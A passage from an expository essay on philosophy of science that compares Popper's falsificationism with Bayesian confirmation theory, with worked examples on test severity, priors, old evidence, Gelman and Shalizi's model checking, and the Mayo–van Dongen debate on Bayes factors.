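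She also needs to know where the errors are small. Newton's theory is measurably wrong about Mercury's orbit and about starlight near the sun, but for a satellite near the earth, general relativity changes the predicted acceleration by only a few parts in a billion. *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* (2012) describes restricting Newton's theory to bodies that interact only by gravity, within a definite volume, and stay at least a certain distance apart. With a margin of error added, the restricted claim may be true.

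Popper's rules seem to forbid restricting a refuted theory to the conditions where it still works, because the restriction protects the theory by making it rule out less. Newton's case is different because general relativity, which is more testable than Newton's theory, implies that Newton's predictions are accurate when gravity is weak and speeds are low. The limits come from a better theory, so nobody has to invent them to save the old one. Before 1915, physicists could not have drawn these limits with much confidence.

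Accurate predictions don't show that a theory describes the world correctly. In 1900 Paul Drude treated the electrons in a metal as an ordinary gas, and his theory roughly predicted how a metal's ability to conduct heat is related to its ability to conduct electricity. But he had given the electrons about a hundred times too much capacity to hold heat and a mean squared speed about a hundred times too low, and the two errors almost cancelled out. Arnold Sommerfeld later replaced Drude's theory with one based on quantum mechanics.

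*Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) attributes Drude's success to how close his prediction is to Sommerfeld's, and puts the gap between them at less than 0.00000002 in the standard units. This figure is small only because the quantity itself is about 0.000000024. The usual modern version of Drude's theory gives 0.000000011, a little under half of that. This is a reasonable rough estimate, but it gives no reason to trust the theory's prediction of heat capacity, where only one of its two errors matters.

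### The probability of being nearly right

A Bayesian can give a false theory a probability of 0 and still give a high probability to a claim about that theory. After many tosses with about as many heads as tails, she can be nearly certain that a coin's chance of heads is close to one half, even if she is sure that it is not exactly one half. She can also give a high probability to "Newton's theory predicts the acceleration of satellites to within one part in a million". Statisticians such as Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi work with models that they know to be false.

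Niiniluoto went further and combined probability with verisimilitude. His method is to calculate how close a theory would be to the truth in each possible case, multiply each figure by the probability of that case, and add the results. For example, the evidence might leave three possibilities for the weather. The table shows how many mistakes two reports would contain in each.

| Actual weather | Probability | Mistakes in "not hot, rainy, windy" | Mistakes in "not hot, not rainy, not windy" |
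| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hot, rainy, windy | 0.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Hot, rainy, not windy | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Expected number of mistakes | | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The evidence has refuted "not hot, rainy, windy", while the other report still has a 10% chance of being exactly right. Yet the refuted report has fewer expected mistakes. This explains the preference for a false theory over one that may be true, which neither refutation nor probability could explain alone.

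The method needs a prior probability for each possibility and a way of counting mistakes, so Miller's objection applies to it too. An estimate of closeness can also get worse as true information comes in. Someone who believes only that the number of planets is either 7 or 100, and then correctly learns that there are more than 7, will validly conclude that there are 100 and end up further from the truth than before.

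## What the Bayesian account explains, and what it has to assume

Dorling's verdict on the moon, the doctor's decision about the drug and Niiniluoto's calculation of expected mistakes all depended on Bayes's theorem. Anyone willing to give hypotheses probabilities between 0 and 1 can also derive several of Popper's own rules from the theorem.

### Popper's rules as consequences of the theorem

Refutation is the limiting case of Bayesian updating in which the likelihood is zero. If a hypothesis h rules out the evidence e, then p(e|h) is 0, so the posterior p(h|e) = p(h) × p(e|h) / p(e) is also 0, however high the prior was. A successful prediction raises a hypothesis's probability to 1 only if every rival with a positive prior ruled the result out, so the Bayesian account preserves Popper's asymmetry between refuting and proving.

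The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the calculation as listing the possibilities, setting the probability of those the evidence rules out to zero, and scaling up the probabilities of the rest in proportion until they add up to 1. Popper did not object to the elimination, but he rejected the idea that the scaling up gives the remaining possibilities inductive support.

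Popper's rule that a stray report does not refute a law also follows from the Bayesian account, once we allow for mistaken reports. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.9 to "All ravens are black" and 0.1 to "One raven in 200 is white", and that observers mistake a black raven for a white one once in a thousand times. One report of a white raven lowers the law's probability from 0.9 to 0.6. If a second observer independently looks at the same bird and agrees, the probability falls to about 0.002, because two independent mistakes about one bird are very unlikely. The second report would have lowered it much less if both observers had looked through the same dirty window.

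Passing a severe test raises a hypothesis's probability more than passing an easy one. Suppose h has a prior probability of 0.1 and entails the result e. The table shows how the probability of h changes when e is observed, depending on how probable e is if h is false.

| Probability of e if h is false | Probability that h passes | Popper's severity, p(e\|h)/p(e) | Posterior of h after passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
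| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.109 | 9.2 | 0.92 |

Popper's own measure of severity is the factor by which Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis to get the posterior. Poletiek (2009), in *Popper's Severity of Test as an intuitive probabilistic model of hypothesis testing*, thinks the measure also describes how people test hypotheses in everyday life.

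Multiplying the second column by the last gives 0.1 in every row, so a severe test doesn't favour the hypothesis on average. The larger gain from passing exactly balances the larger risk of failing. The Bayesian account also explains Popper's remark that repeating a test adds little. After many successes the next one is nearly certain, so its severity is close to 1.

How much more a severe test counts depends on how one measures support. Easwaran (2011) notes in *Bayesianism II* that the usual Bayesian measures agree about whether evidence supports a hypothesis but can disagree drastically about which evidence matters more. For example, raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.1 is a larger change than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 if one compares ratios (100 against 1.8), but a smaller change if one compares differences (about 0.1 against 0.4).

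### The reward for precise predictions

Suppose an experiment has a hundred possible outcomes. One theory implies that the outcome will be number 37, and another gives all hundred the same probability. If 37 comes up, the likelihoods are 1 and 0.01, so the odds of the precise theory against the vague one rise by a factor of 100. If anything else comes up, the precise theory is refuted.

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One weather theory predicts rain in Turin on three days next month, and the other names the three days. There are 4,060 ways to choose three days out of thirty, so if the vaguer theory gives each the same probability, rain on the named days favors the more specific theory by a factor of 4,060.

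They also work through an invented trial of two treatments for veterans with post-traumatic stress. A vague hypothesis puts treatment A's success rate below 50% and treatment B's above 50%. A specific one puts A between 20% and 30% and B between 70% and 80%. The table compares each hypothesis with a model that treats every pair of rates as equally likely. The last row, added here, applies their method to a disappointing trial.

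| Successes with A and with B | Factor for the specific hypothesis | Factor for the vague hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 4, 3 of 4 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 of 20, 15 of 20 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 10 of 20, 10 of 20 | 0.06 | 1 |

Results from eight patients support the specific hypothesis better than results from forty support the vague one. The vague hypothesis covers a quarter of the possible pairs of rates, so it can never gain more than a factor of 4. The specific hypothesis covers a hundredth of them and could gain up to a factor of 100, but it also loses much more when it is wrong.

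Popper's point that a special case is never more probable than the general law still stands, but it applies only when one hypothesis implies the other. "The outcome will be 37" implies "The outcome will be between 1 and 100", but it does not imply the vague theory, which gives each of those outcomes a chance of one in a hundred. The two theories can't both be true, so the precise one can become more probable than the vague one.

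The same happens with the planets. Suppose the prior probabilities are 0.1 for circular orbits, 0.6 for non-circular ellipses, and 0.3 for other shapes. Suppose also that an instrument can distinguish a hundred levels of elongation, and that the last two hypotheses each give a probability of 0.01 to a reading of no elongation. After that reading, the probability of circular orbits rises to 0.92 and that of non-circular ellipses falls to 0.06. "All planets move in ellipses", which includes circles, now has a probability of 0.97, still higher than that of its special case, circular orbits.

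### Where the priors come from

In these examples each hypothesis gave the evidence a definite probability, so Bayes's theorem could show how the evidence should change our confidence in the hypotheses. The theorem helps much less with Hume's question about inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. As with Carnap's weights, whether a hundred black ravens should make someone more confident that the next one will be black depends on her prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, with some consistent priors, they should even make her less confident.

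Subjective Bayesians, such as de Finetti's followers, accept this. Objective Bayesians add a requirement of impartiality, usually an even spread of belief over the possibilities, and so face the cube factory problem. Subjective Bayesians often answer, as Savage did, that people with different priors will agree once they have enough evidence.

Evidence sometimes brings people with different priors into agreement quickly. If an urn is either all white or half white, each white ball drawn doubles the odds of "all white", so someone who began at one in a million reaches even odds after twenty white balls and 99% after twenty-seven. But evidence can't produce agreement when rival hypotheses predict it equally well. Every green emerald found before 2100 leaves the odds of "green" against "grue" unchanged, so two people who disagree about grue today will disagree just as much in 2099.

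The general theorems show that a person's probabilities will, with probability 1, concentrate on the truth if the truth was among the possibilities she started with and the evidence is rich enough. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, stress that "with probability 1" means according to her own prior, so she considers herself certain to find the truth even if it was not among her possibilities.

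Suppose a coin is fair, but a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60%, and starts with even odds between them. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of a hundred heads would be ordinary, and it would put her odds for 60% at about 4 × 10^17 to 1. Later the tails will take the lead, and she will become just as certain of 40%. She will keep switching between these two false hypotheses forever, and most of the time she will be extremely confident in one of them.

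Bayesians can defend their use of priors only in part. Where rival hypotheses make different predictions, evidence can overcome any prior that is not zero. Where they make the same predictions, Popper's method cannot separate them either, and a Bayesian at least has to state the preference as a number that others can question. Reporting the result for several priors also shows how much of the conclusion comes from the evidence. None of this justifies the priors, so it does not answer Hume's question, which was about justification.

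### Theories nobody has thought of

The last row of the severity table is based on the assumption that the result would have a probability of 0.01 if h were false. As in Dorling's calculations, that figure has to cover theories that nobody has formulated, which philosophers group together as the catch-all hypothesis.

Suppose h has a prior probability of 0.1 and implies the result. Its known rivals have a combined prior of 0.8, and the result has a probability of 0.01 under them. Unknown theories have the remaining 0.1. If the result has a probability of 0 under the unknown theories, the posterior probability of h is 0.93. If it has a probability of 0.5 under them, the posterior is 0.63, and if they all imply it, the posterior is 0.48. Nobody can say how probable h is, because the probability of the result under the unknown theories can't be known.

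The usual reply is to compare h only with its known rivals. The result favours h over those rivals by a factor of 100, whatever the unknown ones imply. Robert, a committed Bayesian, adds that statisticians calculate the probability of the data separately for each model, so they can add a new model later without redoing the earlier calculations. He also thinks it's self-defeating to demand that the comparison include every possible rival, because someone can always construct a model that fits the data perfectly.

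The reply faces Mayo's objection to likelihoods, that both theories in a comparison may be false. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, illustrates this with an example from van Dongen and colleagues. One white swan refutes "All swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis by an infinite factor. If three swans out of ten turn out to be white, the factor is still infinite, but the data are about 30,000 times more probable under "30% of swans are white" than under "90%". Mayo calls it a fallacy to take the comparison with "All swans are black" as good evidence for the 90% hypothesis.

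A Bayesian can avoid that mistake by including every proportion from 0 to 1 among the hypotheses, and Mayo agrees that her complaint applies to Bayes factors as tests, not to all Bayesian inference. Nobody has a similar list of every possible theory of gravity. For gravity, a Bayesian can say that general relativity is far more probable than Newton's theory with Vulcan, and that its probability is high if no better theory remains to be found. Popper's comparative judgments of corroboration don't depend on that condition, but they also don't imply that general relativity is probably true.

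### Evidence known in advance

Astronomers had known about the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the advance of Mercury's perihelion long before Einstein derived the figure in 1915. Physicists regard it as some of the best evidence for general relativity, but Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayesians seem unable to count it as evidence. If everyone is already certain of e, then p(e) and p(e|h) are both 1, so p(h|e) equals p(h) and e does not support h. Popper's measure of severity has the same problem if his background knowledge includes e, because the ratio p(e|h)/p(e) is then 1.

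Some Bayesians reply that scientists discovered in 1915 that the theory implies the 43 arcseconds, and that learning this raised its probability. That may describe the excitement of 1915, but Mercury's orbit is still evidence for students today, who learn the theory and its success together. Howson suggested asking instead how confident people would have been in the theory if they had not known about Mercury's orbit. It can be hard to say what they would have believed, or whether anyone would have been looking for a new theory.

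Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, argues that p(e|h) is the degree to which h supports e, and that it is a mistake to treat it as anyone's degree of belief. On his view, it stays the same when somebody finds out that e is true. He argues from cases like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose a woman draws a white ball, puts it back, and draws a white ball again. She then learns that someone had tossed a fair coin to choose between an all-white urn and a half-white one. The right probability for "all white" is now 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/4), or 0.8. This calculation gives two white balls a probability of 1/4 on the half-white hypothesis, although she saw them and has no doubt about their colour. If she used her actual degree of belief, 1, the result would be 0.5, and the draws would have made no difference.

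This is the best reply, since it matches how people calculate in simple cases. It also brings back something like the logical relations of Keynes and Carnap, which Ramsey said he could not perceive. Climenhaga allows that degrees of support might be imprecise, or that more than one set of them might be acceptable. The urn fixes the figure of 1/4, but for Mercury someone still has to judge how strongly Newtonian physics supported a discrepancy of 43 arcseconds, as Costa did with his bell curve.

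### Models that everyone knows to be false

Gelman and Shalizi defend Bayesian methods but reject most of the philosophy that usually comes with them. On the usual view, a scientist gives each rival model a prior probability and updates it as data come in. They say that nothing like this happens in good applied work. In social science, they argue, everyone agrees that all the models are false and could reject any of them with a moderate amount of data, so an honest statistician's degree of belief in such a model is 0 from the start.

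They therefore treat the prior as one of the model's assumptions, not as a record of anyone's beliefs. It makes the estimates less sensitive to chance variation in the data. A statistician can compare its consequences with observations, as with any other assumption.

To make the comparison, she fits the model to the data, uses the fitted model to simulate many new data sets, and checks whether the real data resemble them. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row and then tails ten times in a row. She assumes that the tosses are independent and that every possible chance of heads is equally probable beforehand. Her posterior is a sensible curve centred on one half, which reveals no problem. But the real record switches between heads and tails only once, and only about one simulated record in 1,900 switches so rarely. This casts doubt on the assumption of independence, and she found the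 problem without any rival hypothesis.

In one of Gelman and Shalizi's examples, a study of American voters, Gelman's team began with a model in which some states were more Republican than others but income had the same effect on voting everywhere. Graphs of the survey answers against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. When the researchers let the effect of income vary by state, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, they tried to extend this model to ethnic groups, found that it failed too, and expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

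Another study examined the effects of redrawing a state's electoral districts. In the standard model, redistricting shifts the balance towards one party by a constant amount, but a graph showed that this did not fit. Redistricting mainly reduced any existing bias, whichever party it favoured, and the researchers would have missed this if they had only estimated the constant.

Gelman and Shalizi object to giving several models probabilities and comparing them, because the result can depend heavily on details that hardly affect anything else. Berger and Sellke's comparison of an exact value with a spread of alternatives illustrates the problem. Suppose a measurement is two standard errors above zero. One model implies that the true value is exactly zero, and the other gives it a bell-curve distribution centred on zero. If the curve has a width of 10 standard errors, the Bayes factor is 1.4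 in favour of zero. If the width is 100, the factor is 14, and if it is 1,000, the factor is 135. Yet with all three widths, the second model's estimate of the true value is 2.0 standard errors above zero, give or take 1.0. The advantage that the Bayes factor gives to precise predictions is therefore only as reliable as the description of the vague theory. Gelman and Shalizi prefer to build a larger model that contains both, and to use the data to estimate how much of each it needs.

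Gelman and Shalizi consider Popper largely right about induction and the testing of models, but not about the details. They argue that modus tollens is not enough for statistical hypotheses, and they count corroboration and verisimilitude among his failures. They already know that a model is false, so they check it to learn how it fails, not to refute it for its own sake. They compare this with physics around 1900, when Mercury's orbit and several other anomalies showed that Newton's physics was in trouble, although nobody had a replacement.

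Committed Bayesians answer that checking a hypothesis without a rival depends on alternatives more than it seems to. Van Dongen and colleagues write that "A theory must always be tested against a competitor", because improbable data do not make a hypothesis improbable unless something else explains them better. Robert mostly agrees with Gelman and Shalizi's general view, but he sees no point in rejecting a hypothesis without an alternative, since the statistician then needs another model to continue with.

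The coin illustrates their case. The statistician presumably counted changes from heads to tails because she suspected that each toss might depend on the last, and she could have made that a hypothesis. If the hypothesis gives equal weight beforehand to every possible probability of repeating the previous result, the record favours dependent tosses over independent ones by a factor of about 5,100.

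That calculation is better than the check, because it shows how much the alternative improves on the original. But she can do it only after thinking of the alternative, and Gelman and Shalizi's graphs gave them new ideas. Similarly, updating would have kept the person who considered only 40% and 60% for her coin certain of a falsehood, and would never have shown her that both values were wrong. If she had simulated 10,000 tosses at 60%, she would have found about 6,000 heads, give or take 49, against the 5,050 in her record. Bayes's theorem describes how to learn within a set of hypotheses, and deciding that the set is wrong takes something closer to Popper's kind of test. These checks can miss real faults, because a model fitted to the data will resemble them more easily, and statisticians disagree about how often this happens.

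### Severity and Bayes factors

Van Dongen and colleagues try to combine severity with Bayes factors by addressing severity when the experiment is planned. They recommend choosing specific, contrasting hypotheses and enough subjects that the experiment will probably produce strong evidence and rarely mislead. In their example, which compares no effect with a moderate one, a study with 36 people in each group has a 55% chance of being inconclusive and a 9.6% chance of favouring "no effect" if the effect is real. With 190 people in each group, the chance of misleading evidence is 1% or less.

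They also criticise Mayo's own calculation. In her water plant, an average of 152°F gives "above 153" a severity of only 0.16. That figure would be the same if the normal temperature were 100°F instead of 150°F, although they argue that 152 would then clearly call for emergency measures. Mayo replies that an average fifty standard errors above normal would make engineers suspect the thermometer, and that comparing 153 only with 100 would also support 154, which the readings count against. Her answer is sound as a point about evidence, but severity was never meant to settle whether to act on 152 when 153 is a disaster. That decision also depends on the consequences of acting or not acting.

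Mayo's main objection is that van Dongen and colleagues cannot deliver the account of evidence they promise. They define evidence for a claim as a high Bayes factor together with a low probability of misleading evidence. But they accept that severity makes no difference to the Bayes factor once the data are in, so the second condition has no effect when it matters most.

The engineers at the water plant could exploit this by stopping only when they had the average they wanted. If the mean is exactly 150 and they stop at three standard errors above it, the Bayes factor favours the best-fitting alternative by 90, but they chose that alternative after seeing the data. If they had instead fixed a bell curve of alternatives beforehand, as wide as the spread of single readings, and had taken 10,000 readings to reach three standard errors, the factor would be 0.9, slightly in favour of the true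 hypothesis. When the alternatives are fixed beforehand and the true hypothesis gives the data definite probabilities, the Bayes factor against it behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the engineers continue.

That protects them only if they fixed the alternative in advance. Mayo's harder case is a medical trial that finds no overall benefit, after which the researchers search through subgroups until one seems to benefit. A Bayesian should not report the Bayes factor for that subgroup alone. If one of twenty subgroups has a factor of 40 and the others have 0.3 each, and each was equally likely beforehand to be the one that benefits, the factor for "the drug helps exactly one of these groups" is the average, 2.3. Mayo would still say that a low prior for the chosen subgroup misdescribes the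 problem, which is that the search was bound to find something. In practice, the Bayesian correction and Mayo's both require knowing how many subgroups the researchers tried.

Some recent work treats the two ideas as closer than Mayo does. Costa uses the Bayes factor to measure how severe a test is, and credits Jeffreys with the idea. Pollanen proposes a threshold for a "severity-like" standard, which depends on how strong a test is relative to the prior. If one in ten tested hypotheses is true, as in Pollanen's earlier calculation, and scientists want 95% of their positive findings to be true, then a positive result must be 171 times as probable when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. A test that detects 80% of real effects would then need a significance level of about 0.005, a tenth of the usual 0.05. More than eighty researchers had proposed the same level in 2018. The calculation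 combines Mayo's error rates with a prior, so it is only as reliable as the estimate that one hypothesis in ten is true.
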